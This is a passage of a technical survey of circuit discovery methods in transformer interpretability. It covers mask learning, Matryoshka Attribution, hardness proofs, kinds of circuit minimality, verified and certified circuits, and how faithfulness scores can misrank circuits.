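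In the five-edge example, A3 adds an expected 3(1 − θ₄), because it only matters when A4 is off. That is 1.5 when θ₄ is 0.5, but only 0.3 when θ₄ is 0.9. As the probability of one OR edge rises, the other adds less, so learning settles on one of the two. A1 adds an expected θ₂, so whether the AND pair is kept still depends on the starting probabilities. With a penalty of 0.45 per edge, the pair is worth keeping, since it adds 1 and its total penalty is 0.9. But if both probabilities start at 0.4, each edge adds less than its penalty, and both probabilities fall to zero.

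On IOI, Li and Janson found a 385-edge circuit with a KL divergence of 0.22. The smallest ACDC circuit of similar quality had about twice as many edges. Their method also beat hard concrete sampling on edges at every circuit size, on both IOI and Greater-Than. The comparison did not include Edge Pruning's node masks and sparsity schedule, so it does not quite show that their method beats Edge Pruning.

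Gradient descent can also learn what to put in place of the removed edges. Li and Janson's "optimal ablation" replaces each node's output with the constant that harms performance least. For 1,000-edge IOI circuits, this lowered the KL divergence by 32% compared with using values from corrupted prompts. That reduction comes from changing the test as well as the circuit.

Mueller and colleagues included uniform gradient sampling, with corrupted prompts, in their 2025 benchmark. Its CMD on IOI was 0.03 for both GPT-2 and Qwen, about the same as EAP-IG's 0.03 and 0.02. On multiple-choice questions with Qwen, it was worse than EAP-IG, at 0.20 compared with 0.08. They could not run it on the larger models because of memory limits. They note that it did not perform best even though it considers many edges at once.

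This is a good reason not to assume that joint optimisation must perform best. The benchmark also suits masks poorly, because it turns each method's output into a ranking and tests it at ten sizes, and there is no particular reason to expect a mask trained under one sparsity penalty to rank edges well at the other sizes. CPR suits masks even less, because a method trained to match the model and not to exceed it would be expected to score near 1. In later tests by Arora and colleagues, uniform gradient sampling had CPRs of 0.96, 0.98 and 1.08 in the same three settings.

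### Filtering by score first

Training masks for every edge is slow, and most edges probably don't matter. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) therefore runs edge attribution patching first, discards edges with very low absolute scores, and uses Edge Pruning to train masks for the rest. The scores also set the masks' starting values.

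On IOI in GPT-2 small, with about 94% of edges removed, the results were:

| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | KL | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.698 | 3.13 | – | 4 seconds |
| Edge Pruning | 0.772 | 3.48 | 0.190 | 2,921 seconds |
| Hybrid | 0.759 | 3.42 | 0.188 | 1,579 seconds |

The hybrid takes 46% less time and achieves nearly the same quality. This result comes from one task on one model, and Gu and colleagues did not tune the filter's threshold.

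They also argue that the generous threshold protects edges that matter only in combination with other edges. Their example is the S-inhibition heads, which attribution patching partly missed at high sparsity and the hybrid kept. The example is odd because removing these heads one at a time does reveal their importance. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements, S-inhibition head 8.6 had the largest noising effect of any head.

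Filtering edges by score before running Edge Pruning can discard backup edges whose scores are near zero. In the five-edge example, A3 and A4 both have a noising score of 0, so even the most lenient filter discards both. Edge Pruning then chooses among A1, A2 and A5, and can reach at most 1.5 out of 4.5. Lowering the threshold doesn't help much, because any filter that keeps a dormant backup also keeps thousands of irrelevant edges with the same score.

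The harm depends on which edges the filter drops. If it keeps the main edge and drops only the backup, the circuit can still be faithful but is less complete. If redundancy hides both edges from the filter, the circuit loses the function they perform. Edges that only partly back each other up are safer. In the graded version of the example, each OR edge scores 0.9 and would pass easily. But even a backup edge that passes starts with a low mask value, which mask learning then has to raise.

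Denoising or integrated gradients might make a better filter. Denoising gives A3 and A4 a score of 3 each, and integrated gradients gives them 1.5 each, so either method would keep the pair. Gu and colleagues did not test either one.

### One ranking for every size

Edge Pruning needs a new run for each circuit size. *Matryoshka Attribution*, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, trains a single ranking for all sizes, and takes its name from the nested Russian dolls. Every edge has a score s(e), starting at 0. Each training step then does the following:

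1. Draw a random budget k, anywhere from one edge to all but one.
2. Find the number c for which the masks σ(s(e) + c) add up to k.
3. Run the model with those masks and compute the loss.
4. Update all the scores by gradient descent.

The objective is the average loss over budgets. It needs no sparsity penalty because step 2 fixes the size exactly. Keeping the highest-scoring edges gives a circuit of any chosen size.

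An edge's update is proportional to

α(e)(1 − α(e)) × (G(e) − Ḡ),

where G(e) is how much opening the edge's mask further would reduce the loss, and Ḡ is a weighted average of the same quantity over all edges. The first factor is largest for masks near one half, so each step mostly settles disputes at the current cut-off. An edge rises only if it helps more than its competitors do, given everything else that is partly on.

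Arora and colleagues prove that the first step of plain gradient descent gives, on average, a version of integrated gradients. All the masks are equal at that point, so a random budget amounts to a random position between the corrupted and clean runs. Later steps differ because the masks are no longer equal. In an experiment on whole components that isolated the value of these later steps, average CPR was 1.33 with learning switched off, about the same as for integrated gradients, and 2.06 with it on.

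A single ranking can't always give the best circuit at every size. In the five-edge example, the best two-edge circuit contains A5, but the best three-edge circuit doesn't. The loss from using one ranking can be small, though. The best circuits of one to four edges output 15 in total when each is chosen separately, and the best nested sequence, in which each circuit contains the smaller ones, outputs 14.5.

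Arora and colleagues examined whether smaller circuits nest inside larger ones in real models by training ordinary masks separately at different sparsities. On average, 90% of the components in a smaller circuit were also in the larger one for a node version of Edge Pruning, and 97% for a simpler mask method. Choosing the best mask for each size took about 50 times as much computation as Matryoshka Attribution and still gave a CPR about 0.2 lower. So requiring circuits to nest doesn't seem to hurt performance much for heads and MLP blocks. Edges might behave differently, since there are far more of them and more ways to swap one for another.

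The soft masks handle exact redundancy poorly. A3 and A4 start with equal scores and receive equal updates, so they stay tied. If they finish at the top, the three-edge circuit includes both and uses one of its places on a redundant edge. Real edges are rarely this symmetric. A variant that switches edges fully on or off in the forward pass would break such ties, and it did slightly better on edges, with an average CPR of 6.88 instead of 6.59.

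Those numbers are very high for this benchmark. On its private test set, Matryoshka Attribution scored 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. The table averages edge-circuit results over twelve model-task combinations in the validation data. Compactness is the share of prompts on which the circuit ranks the right answer above the wrong one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale, so small circuits count for much more than they do in CPR.

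| Method | CPR | Compactness |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 1.56 | 0.93 |
| Edge Pruning, one sparsity target | 2.53 | 0.56 |
| Matryoshka, all budgets equally likely | 6.59 | 0.83 |
| Matryoshka, small budgets more likely | 6.29 | 0.92 |

On the test data, Matryoshka Attribution beat EAP-IG on CPR in all twelve settings. On compactness, the standard version does worse than the gradient scores, and favouring small budgets in training only brings it about level. That change also lowers CPR slightly, so the choice of budgets involves a trade-off between performance at different circuit sizes, even if nesting itself does little harm.

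The CPR lead comes from training on almost exactly what CPR measures, since the loss rewards a large logit difference and the budgets are spread evenly over circuit sizes. EAP-IG involves no such optimisation. A CPR of 6.59 also means that the circuits favour the right answer several times more strongly than the model does. Since CMD can't be smaller than the gap between CPR and 1, the same rankings must have an average CMD of at least 5.6, compared with about 0.7 for a random ordering. The rankings are therefore excellent at finding edges that push towards the right answer, but the resulting circuits reproduce the model's behaviour very poorly. The algorithm accepts any differentiable loss, so one could train it to match the model's output instead, which would give a more interesting ranking for anyone who wants to know how the model does the task.

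## Proofs of hardness and circuits with verified properties

None of the methods so far is guaranteed to find the smallest faithful circuit. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee this for every network, unless some widely believed conjectures are false. They study multilayer perceptrons, which are plain stacks of neuron layers like the MLP blocks in a transformer. They define a circuit as a set of neurons and set the output of all other neurons to zero.

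### Why the smallest circuit is hard to find

The basic problem is to find, given a network, one input and a size limit, a circuit within the limit that produces the same output as the whole network. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if one can check a proposed solution quickly, in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Here, checking takes a single run of the proposed circuit. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, because a fast algorithm for any one of them would give a fast algorithm for every other problem in NP.

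Having many candidates is not enough to make a problem hard. GPT-2 small has about 3 × 10²⁸ different sets of 26 attention heads, but if the heads' effects simply added up, sorting them would find the best set at once. The hardness proof relies on interactions. It starts from the clique problem, which is known to be NP-complete: in a group where some people know each other, are there k people who all know each other? Any such group can be turned into a four-layer network:

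- A single input neuron feeds one neuron for each person.
- Each pair of acquaintances has a neuron that is on only if both people's neurons are on.
- The output neuron is on if at least k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons are on, which is the number of pairs among k people.

A circuit of at most k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons that keeps the output on must include the input neuron, the output neuron and k(k − 1)/2 pair neurons, which leaves room for only k people. But k people form that many pairs of acquaintances only if they all know each other. A circuit of this size therefore exists exactly when the group contains a clique of k people, so a fast way to find small circuits would also solve the clique problem. For k = 3, the circuit has eight neurons, consisting of three people, three pairs, the input and the output.

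The pair neurons are AND gates, and scoring neurons one at a time gives no information about them. If the group has many acquaintances, removing any one person or pair leaves the output on, so every noising effect is zero. Switching on one person or pair in a network that is otherwise off leaves the output off, so every denoising effect is zero too.

The network in this proof always has four layers, so restricting the search to shallow networks doesn't help. Looking only for small circuits doesn't help either. One can try every set of k neurons, but in a network of n neurons the number of sets grows roughly as nᵏ. Some NP-hard problems have faster algorithms, whose running time grows steeply only with k, so that doubling n multiplies the time by a fixed factor regardless of k. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the circuit problem is W[1]-hard, which means that no such algorithm exists for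 it if a standard conjecture holds. This remains true even when the depth, the largest weight and the numbers of inputs and outputs are also small.

Finding a circuit only slightly larger than the smallest one is also hard. The same paper rules out fast algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, and fast algorithms that can get within any percentage of it we choose. It also rules out three kinds of algorithm that may occasionally give a wrong answer or take too long. These results do not exclude a fast algorithm whose circuits are always at most, say, twice the smallest size.

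The problem is even harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Checking even one proposed circuit can take 2ⁿ runs, one for each combination of n on-off inputs. The all-inputs problem is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems about whether something exists that works in all cases. In practice, SAT solvers, which search for values that satisfy a logical formula, handle many NP-complete problems well. One can efficiently translate the one-input problem into such a formula, but probably not the all-inputs problem.

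Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this gap partly explains why circuits that look faithful on test data often fail elsewhere. But any finite set of test prompts can miss the inputs on which a circuit fails, and this simpler explanation is enough.

### Checking for backups

Another of their problems resembles Wang and colleagues' completeness test. Given a set H of suspect neurons and a number k, the task is to decide whether the output stays the same no matter which k or fewer members of H are removed. If it does, the network has enough redundancy to cover any such loss.

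This problem is coNP-complete. When the answer to a coNP problem is "no", there is always a proof that is easy to check, but there may not be one for a "yes". Here, a single group of neurons whose removal changes the output proves a "no", while proving a "yes" seems to require ruling out every group.

When the set H of candidate components is small, one can test all 2^|H| of its subsets. For the eleven name movers and backups in GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, this takes 2,048 runs per prompt. The computation grows steeply with the size of H but only mildly with the size of the network. Covering every possible input also requires the number of input neurons to be small. Checking a short list of candidates for redundancy is therefore feasible, but this result doesn't help choose the list. Without a list, finding a small group of neurons whose removal changes the output is again NP-complete.

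Counting a network's sufficient circuits is #P-complete, which makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. So in general there is no quick way to tell whether the circuit a search returns is the only one or one of thousands.

### From worst cases to trained transformers

These worst-case theorems rule out a fast algorithm that works on every network, and their proofs use networks built to encode hard computational problems. They don't establish how hard it is to find circuits in any particular trained model. GPT-2 small could have circuits that are easy to find, for instance if most of its interactions are weak or follow a simple pattern. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence is against it, since existing methods often give unfaithful or inconsistent circuits. That evidence is ambiguous, because crude methods could fail in the same way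 on an easy problem.

Finding minimal circuits of neurons in arbitrary transformers is at least as hard as in multilayer perceptrons, because transformers contain them. The theorems' implications for edges between whole heads and MLP blocks are less clear, since there are far fewer of these than there are neurons. A version of the problem with patched activations, which uses values from other inputs instead of zeros, is also NP-hard. But the proofs require the output to match exactly, and a faithfulness of 0.9 might be easier to achieve. Adolfi and colleagues name approximate outputs as a direction for future work.

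NP-hardness is also a poor guide to how long a solver will take on a given problem. Integer programming is NP-hard in general, but Nikankin and colleagues used it to select edges in GPT-2 small.

Adolfi and colleagues also identify an easy version of the problem, in which the goal is only to find a circuit that works and one neuron whose removal would break it. They call such a circuit quasi-minimal and argue that ACDC, which removes edges one at a time, is well suited to finding such circuits. Because ACDC runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the harder problems in general.

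### Four kinds of minimality

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* puts quasi-minimality at the bottom of a scale with four levels. It assumes some yes-or-no test of faithfulness, such as a KL divergence below a threshold. A circuit that passes the test is

- quasi-minimal if it has at least one component whose removal makes it fail;
- locally minimal if removing any single component makes it fail;
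- subset-minimal if removing any group of components makes it fail;
- cardinally minimal if no faithful circuit anywhere in the model has fewer components.

The paper illustrates these with a network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components:

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₆ | always 0 |

The output is the XOR of all six values. Any value XORed with itself gives 0, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is x₂. A removed component contributes 0. A circuit is faithful if it outputs x₂ for all four possible inputs.

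The circuit {v₁} is cardinally minimal. The circuit {v₂, v₄} is subset-minimal, because x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) equals x₂ and neither component works alone. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} is only locally minimal, because removing v₂ or v₃ alone breaks it, but removing both leaves v₁, which is faithful.

The paper gives {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, but this circuit is also locally minimal. Removing a component v from a faithful circuit changes the output from x₂ to x₂ XOR v, which equals x₂ only if v is always 0. Only v₆ is always 0, so it is the only component that can be removed alone without making the circuit unfaithful. The full network is a correct example, since it stays faithful without v₆ but not without v₁.

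### How many checks each kind takes

Binary search finds a quasi-minimal circuit in very few checks. With the components in some order, the candidate steps are removing the first one, the first two, and so on. Removing none leaves a faithful circuit and removing all does not, so the circuit must fail at some step in between. The search finds such a step by testing the midpoint and then repeating on one half. The component removed at that step is the breaking point.

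| Method | Result | Checks for n components | GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | quasi-minimal | about log₂ n | 15 |
| One greedy pass | passes through a quasi-minimal circuit | n | 32,491 |
| Greedy passes until nothing changes | locally minimal | up to n(n + 1)/2 | 528 million |

Edges can be removed in order of attribution score, starting with the lowest. Binary search then finds a top-k circuit that would fail without its lowest-scoring edge, but the search guarantees nothing about the other edges.

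A search with a stronger guarantee can return a larger circuit. In the XOR network, greedy removal deletes v₆ and keeps the other five components, whatever the order and however many passes it makes. Binary search from v₆ down to v₁ first removes v₆, v₅ and v₄ together, which leaves the output unchanged. It then finds that v₃ cannot also be removed, and returns {v₁, v₂, v₃} after two checks. Its circuit is smaller because it removes v₄ and v₅ in one step, while greedy removal tests them separately.

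The same failure occurs in networks of ordinary neurons. On inputs between 0 and 1, let the output be ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, with a separate hidden unit for each of the three terms. The output equals x, so the last term alone is enough to produce it. But removing any one unit changes the output, so greedy removal keeps all three. Adding more cancelling pairs can make the greedy circuit arbitrarily large, while a single hidden unit is still enough. A trained model could contain something similar if one head adds a signal and another subtracts it.

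### When greedy removal gives a subset-minimal circuit

Both examples depend on the fact that adding components can make a faithful circuit unfaithful. For instance, {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} is not. A faithfulness test is monotone if every circuit containing a faithful circuit is also faithful. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that with a monotone test, one greedy pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit.

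Suppose the pass ends with a circuit C that contains a smaller faithful circuit C′. Pick a component in C but not in C′. When the search tested this component, the circuit still contained all of C, so removing the component would have left a circuit containing C′. By monotonicity, that remaining circuit would have been faithful, and the search would have removed the component. But the component is still in C, so C′ cannot exist.

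This covers an important special case of a problem Adolfi and colleagues leave open, which is whether a fast algorithm can always find a subset-minimal circuit of any size for a given input.

Subset-minimal circuits can still be larger than necessary. In the five-edge example, suppose a circuit is faithful if its output is at least 3.5. This test is monotone because adding an edge never lowers the output. If greedy removal removes A5 first, it ends with A1, A2 and one OR edge. That circuit outputs 4, and removing any of its edges lowers the output to 3 or less. But one OR edge and A5 are enough to output 3.5, and greedy removal finds this two-edge circuit if it removes A1 first.

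The usual faithfulness tests are not monotone in GPT-2 small, where negative name movers lower performance on IOI. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* obtains monotonicity from a stricter test based on robust patching. The circuit must stay within a tolerance of the model for every input in a region Z and every combination of values that the removed components can take as the input varies over a region Z′ that includes Z.

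The proof also requires closure under concatenation. If one group of components takes certain values on one input and another group takes certain values on a second input, some single input must produce both sets of values. Putting a component back then gives it a value already tested in combination with the others, so the larger circuit cannot do worse than the worst case checked.

Taken literally, the closure condition fails in almost any network with more than one layer, because a component's value depends on the components that feed into it. If their values come from one image and the component's own value comes from another, no single image can produce the combination unless the component has the same value for both images.

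One possible fix is to let each removed component vary independently over an interval wide enough to include any value the others could cause. This makes the test monotone by construction. The test also becomes harder to pass, because it includes combinations of values that never occur in the real network.

### Blocking sets and the smallest circuit

A blocking set is a group of components that includes at least one member of every faithful circuit. Adolfi and colleagues call this a necessary circuit and prove that finding a small one is NP-hard. When the test is monotone, it is easy to check whether a group is a blocking set by removing it from the full model and seeing whether the model fails.

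*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proves that the smallest set with a member in every blocking set is also the smallest faithful circuit. Such a set C must be faithful. If it were not, the model would fail when everything outside C was removed, so everything outside C would be a blocking set. This is a contradiction, because C has a member in every blocking set but none outside itself.

This leads to an algorithm that tests single components, then pairs, then triples, and collects the groups whose removal breaks the model. After each round, a solver finds the smallest set that contains at least one component from every group collected so far. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this set. If the set is faithful, it is the smallest possible circuit and the search stops.

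In the five-edge example, again with a required output of 3.5, no single edge is a blocking set, but the pairs {A3, A4}, {A1, A5} and {A2, A5} are. The smallest sets that contain an edge from each pair are {A3, A5} and {A4, A5}, and both are faithful. The method finds the best circuits and proves that one edge is not enough because it removes A3 and A4 together.

Without monotonicity, the lower bound can be far too high. Removing any one of v₁ to v₅ breaks the full XOR network, so the algorithm would treat each as a blocking set. It would then conclude that a faithful circuit needs at least five components, although v₁ alone is enough.

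The researchers tested groups of up to three neurons in a network with 31 components, using 50 images of handwritten digits. No circuit they found was smaller than its lower bound, and some greedy circuits matched it. If the test was monotone, those circuits were the smallest possible. A network with 31 components has 4,991 groups of up to three, but GPT-2 small has about 5.7 trillion groups of exactly three edges.

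### Verified circuits in small vision models

Proving that a circuit works across a continuous region requires a neural network verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* joins the full model and a copy of the circuit into a single network with a shared input, then uses a verifier called α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between the two outputs. For robust patching, the model and the circuit instead receive separate inputs, and the model supplies the values of the circuit's removed components.

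They tested this on four image models, using greedy removal with two faithfulness tests. The sampled version checked the circuit on only three images. The verified version also required the circuit to stay within the tolerance when every pixel could change by a small amount. Both set removed components to zero. The components were neurons for handwritten digits and convolutional filters for the other models.

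| Task | Components | Size, sampled | Robust, sampled | Time, sampled | Size, verified | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

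All the verified circuits were robust by construction, because the search removed a component only when the verifier could prove that the circuit still passed without it. The informative results are how often the sampled circuits failed and how few extra components were needed to prevent those failures.

The sampled search was also a weak baseline. It kept removing components as long as the difference stayed within the tolerance on three unaltered images. Its circuits could therefore end up so close to the limit that a small change in the pixels would push the difference past it. Searching with a tighter tolerance and verifying only the final circuit would take much less computation, although it might not always succeed.

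Stronger guarantees required larger circuits. On MNIST, guaranteeing robustness to pixel changes of up to 0.005 required 14.5 neurons on average, while changes of up to 0.05 required 28.8 of the 31. None of the sampled circuits was robust to the larger changes. The results also depend on the faithfulness test. When the circuit only had to keep the right digit ahead of the runner-up by at least half the original margin, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust. The sampled circuits had 5.2 neurons on average, and the verified circuits had 12.0.

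In a separate experiment on the values given to removed components, circuits found by replacing these components with zeros or averages stayed within the tolerance over the full range of possible values in only 33% to 63% of cases. The verified circuits were about the same size, or slightly smaller on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the verified circuits kept about 66 of the 72 filters, so they excluded very little of the network.

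These models are tiny. The MNIST network has about 10,500 parameters, compared with about 124 million in GPT-2 small. Exact verification is NP-hard for ReLU networks. The researchers allowed 45 seconds of search per query and excluded the 1% to 5% of cases in which a sampled circuit's robustness remained undecided. On CIFAR-10, discovery took about 41 seconds per filter. At that rate, one pass over GPT-2 small's edges would take more than two weeks, and each query on a transformer would be far harder. In August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* still described verification and proof methods as limited to small models.

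### Guarantees for GPT-2-sized models

Two papers from 2026 give guarantees for models the size of GPT-2 small, but for different properties. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) ask whether the selected edges would change if someone edited the dataset. They delete each example at random with probability p, run an existing discovery method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. An edge enters the circuit if the method selects it in more than a share τ (such as 95%) of the runs. If the method selects it in less than a share 1 − τ, they certify its exclusion. They leave all other edges undecided and also keep them out of the circuit.

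The number of edits r that the guarantee covers follows from a short calculation. Editing r examples can change the result of a run only if at least one of them survives the random deletion, which has probability 1 − pʳ. An edge selected in a share τ of the runs is therefore still selected in at least τ − (1 − pʳ) of them. To keep this at or above one half,

r ≤ log(1.5 − τ) / log p.

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the guarantee covers one edit. Deleting 99% of the examples in each run extends it to 59 edits, if the discovery method still works on the remaining 1%.

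The calculation guarantees only that an included edge would still be selected in a majority of runs after such edits. Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit as unchanged, which is too strong. Suppose the method selects an edge in 95.1% of runs overall, and in every run where one particular example is present. Without that example, it selects the edge in only 91.8% of runs, and the edge becomes undecided.

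On GPT-2 small, with EAP-IG as the discovery method, certified circuits reached 100% accuracy on IOI with 12.9% of the edges, while ordinary EAP-IG circuits needed 30%. On Greater-Than, certified circuits needed 1% and ordinary ones 4%. Anani and colleagues chose p and τ separately for each task and report the best setting, which probably makes the certified circuits look somewhat better than they are. Storing intermediate results keeps the computation low, at about 2.4 times that of a single run of the discovery method.

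A stable circuit can still be wrong. In the five-edge example, noising gives A3 and A4 a score of zero every time, so the procedure would certify that both belong outside the circuit. If a discovery method instead picked one of the two at random in each run, the procedure would leave both undecided, a risk it shares with Makou and colleagues' majority rule. In both cases, the final circuit would omit the OR gate.

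In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verifies what a circuit computes, but in a modified model. The task is to choose a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened a passage. Somani trained a model the size of GPT-2 small with a simpler activation function and a form of attention that is easier to verify, then removed its LayerNorm.

A search for exact circuits in this model narrowly failed. A 17-edge circuit for quotation marks gave the right answer on 511 of 512 new prompts. For a similar task with brackets, one circuit scored 255 out of 256. The only bracket circuit that made no mistakes on new prompts used all 144 attention heads.

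Somani therefore built a circuit instead. A small program decides where head 7.11 attends, and only weights inside the replaced heads were retrained. The circuit has three edges, running from the embeddings through the first MLP block and the program head to the logits. On a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, every decision is correct, and removing any one edge causes 640 errors, so the circuit is locally minimal. It is also subset-minimal, because its edges form a single path and removing any of them breaks that path. Somani does not claim that it is the smallest possible circuit.

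The circuit also tolerates small changes to the last vector before the logits. Let w and w′ be the output weights for the right and wrong quotation marks. Changing every coordinate of the vector by up to ε lowers the right mark's lead by at most

ε Σ |wᵢ − w′ᵢ|.

The decision is safe if the lead is larger than this, which was true for ε = 0.01 on every prompt. All the checks together took only 67 seconds, partly because the change comes after all the nonlinear steps, whereas in the vision experiments it had to pass through the whole network.

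The guarantee covers only the listed prompts and the choice between two marks. Somani also reports that the circuit fails on an input outside the list.

Redundancy was a problem here too. When Somani first retrained the whole model around two program heads, the model made the right decisions without needing the programs, because it already had a backup route. Before any program was installed, zeroing both original heads had left 1,256 of the 1,280 decisions correct. The verified circuit contains only the path through head 7.11, so it is exact on these prompts but incomplete.

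## When the faithfulness score prefers the worse circuit

Even if a search method handled every interaction correctly and always returned the most faithful circuit within its budget, the result would still depend on the faithfulness score. That score comes from a run in which most of the model's values are replaced. Even a verified circuit is guaranteed only for the test used to verify it.

A small example shows how the replacement values can decide which circuit wins. Let a model's output be

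m = b·x₁ + 0.4·x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ carry the task signal (1 in the clean run, 0 in the corrupted run) and b is a background signal that equals 1 on every prompt. The intact model outputs 1.4. Suppose the circuit has room for one edge. If everything else takes its corrupted value, keeping x₁ gives 1 and keeping x₂ gives 0.4, so x₁ is the better choice. If everything else is set to zero, b disappears as well. Keeping x₁ then gives 0, while keeping x₂ still gives 0.4.

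The ranking reverses because x₁, inside the circuit, interacts with b, outside it. A perfect search that scored circuits using zero ablation would account for this interaction and choose x₂.

### Fragile scores and strict tests

Researchers had already noticed the problem in 2024. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices behind any faithfulness score:

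- the size of the units, such as heads or neurons;
- whether to replace whole components, edges or complete paths;
- the replacement values;
- the token positions;
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one;
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it.

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all of these choices the same way. They conclude that a faithfulness score reflects the researchers' method as well as the circuit.

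If a test keeps every outgoing edge of each component in the circuit, information can travel along edges that the discovery method never selected. Makou and colleagues found that keeping them all raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

The way scores are combined across circuit sizes also affects which method ranks higher. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues compare a method whose circuits recover performance at small sizes with one whose circuits recover it only at larger sizes and then overshoot the full model. The second method scores better on both CPR and CMD, so the paper proposes a different summary score on which the first does better.

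Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, used statistical tests with a pass or fail instead of a single score:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the prompts.
- Independence: after removing the circuit, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
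- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to it.

Two circuits that researchers built into models by hand passed all three tests. The circuit for continuing repeated sequences passed the independence and minimality tests, and the docstring circuit passed only the minimality test. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits failed all three.

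The equivalence test counts how often the circuit beats the model but ignores by how much. A circuit that always scores slightly worse than the model therefore fails, while one that scores far too high on half of the prompts and far too low on the rest can pass. A circuit also passes whenever the data don't rule out that it is ideal, so passing is easier with fewer prompts.

### Pairs of circuits with the same size

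Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether faithfulness scores identify the better of two circuits that are already available. The circuits in each pair are the same size, so neither benefits from keeping more of the model. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, which they call context distortion. They suspect that a circuit's faithfulness score partly reflects its compatibility with the replacement values.

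They measured every circuit in two ways. Faithfulness, F, is the KL divergence from the intact model on 100 validation prompts, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Held-out agreement, Q, is how often the circuit gives the same answer as the intact model on 100 other prompts. For Q, the edges outside the circuit always carry activations from other prompts, with three different replacements for each test prompt. For F, they carry activations from other prompts, averages or zeros. If B is the circuit with the higher Q and W is the other one, faithfulness misranks the pair when

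Q(B) > Q(W) and F(W) > F(B).

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues used published circuits for four tasks instead of running a discovery method. They replaced between one component and 75% of the components in each circuit with others from outside it. The table shows how often faithfulness misranked pairs of these edited circuits. The figures in brackets are the average loss in Q, in percentage points, from choosing the circuit with the higher faithfulness in a misranked pair.

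| Task | Other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

Zero ablation works very badly on Greater-Than. Geng and colleagues made 30 damaged circuits by swapping half of the published circuit's 235 edges, which lowered Q from 99.7% to an average of 56%. With zero ablation, 26 of the 30 had higher faithfulness than the original despite their lower Q.

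They also tested ten small models with known circuits. When they ablated with activations from other prompts, an edited circuit had higher faithfulness but lower Q than the true circuit in only 50 of 1,769 comparisons, and the drop in Q was always less than five points. When they ablated with zeros, this happened in 539 comparisons, and the drop was at least five points in 364 of them.

The second experiment used circuits from four discovery methods, with 30 runs per method on each task. Edge-SP, the only one new here, learns a mask over edges. These are the results for pairs of circuits found by the same method on the four tasks with published circuits:

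| Method | Other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% (1.8) | 23.1% (2.6) | 44.1% (4.1) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Geng and colleagues emphasise the first column, where misranking ranges from 13.2% to 24.4%, because activations from other prompts are the usual choice.

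### Is the worse circuit really worse?

The first column is weaker evidence for context distortion than it appears. In that column, F and Q both use activations from other prompts, so both tests distort the circuit's inputs in the same way. They use different sets of prompts and measure different quantities, and either difference could produce reversals.

KL divergence and answer agreement can disagree sharply. Suppose the intact model gives the right name a probability of 0.55 and the wrong name 0.45. One circuit gives 0.49 and 0.51, which changes the answer but has a KL divergence of only 0.007. Another gives 0.95 and 0.05, which keeps the answer but has a divergence of 0.69. Q ranks the second circuit higher, although the first is much closer to the model's probabilities. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures need not agree, but they still treat Q as the standard for which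 circuit is better.

The misranking rate for discovered circuits hardly changes with the choice of metric. When the replaced edges carry activations from other prompts, the rate is 18.0% with KL divergence, 16.4% with logit difference and 17.6% with probability difference. Geng and colleagues take this as evidence that the problem isn't specific to KL divergence. But all three metrics are graded, while Q measures only whether the final answer matches.

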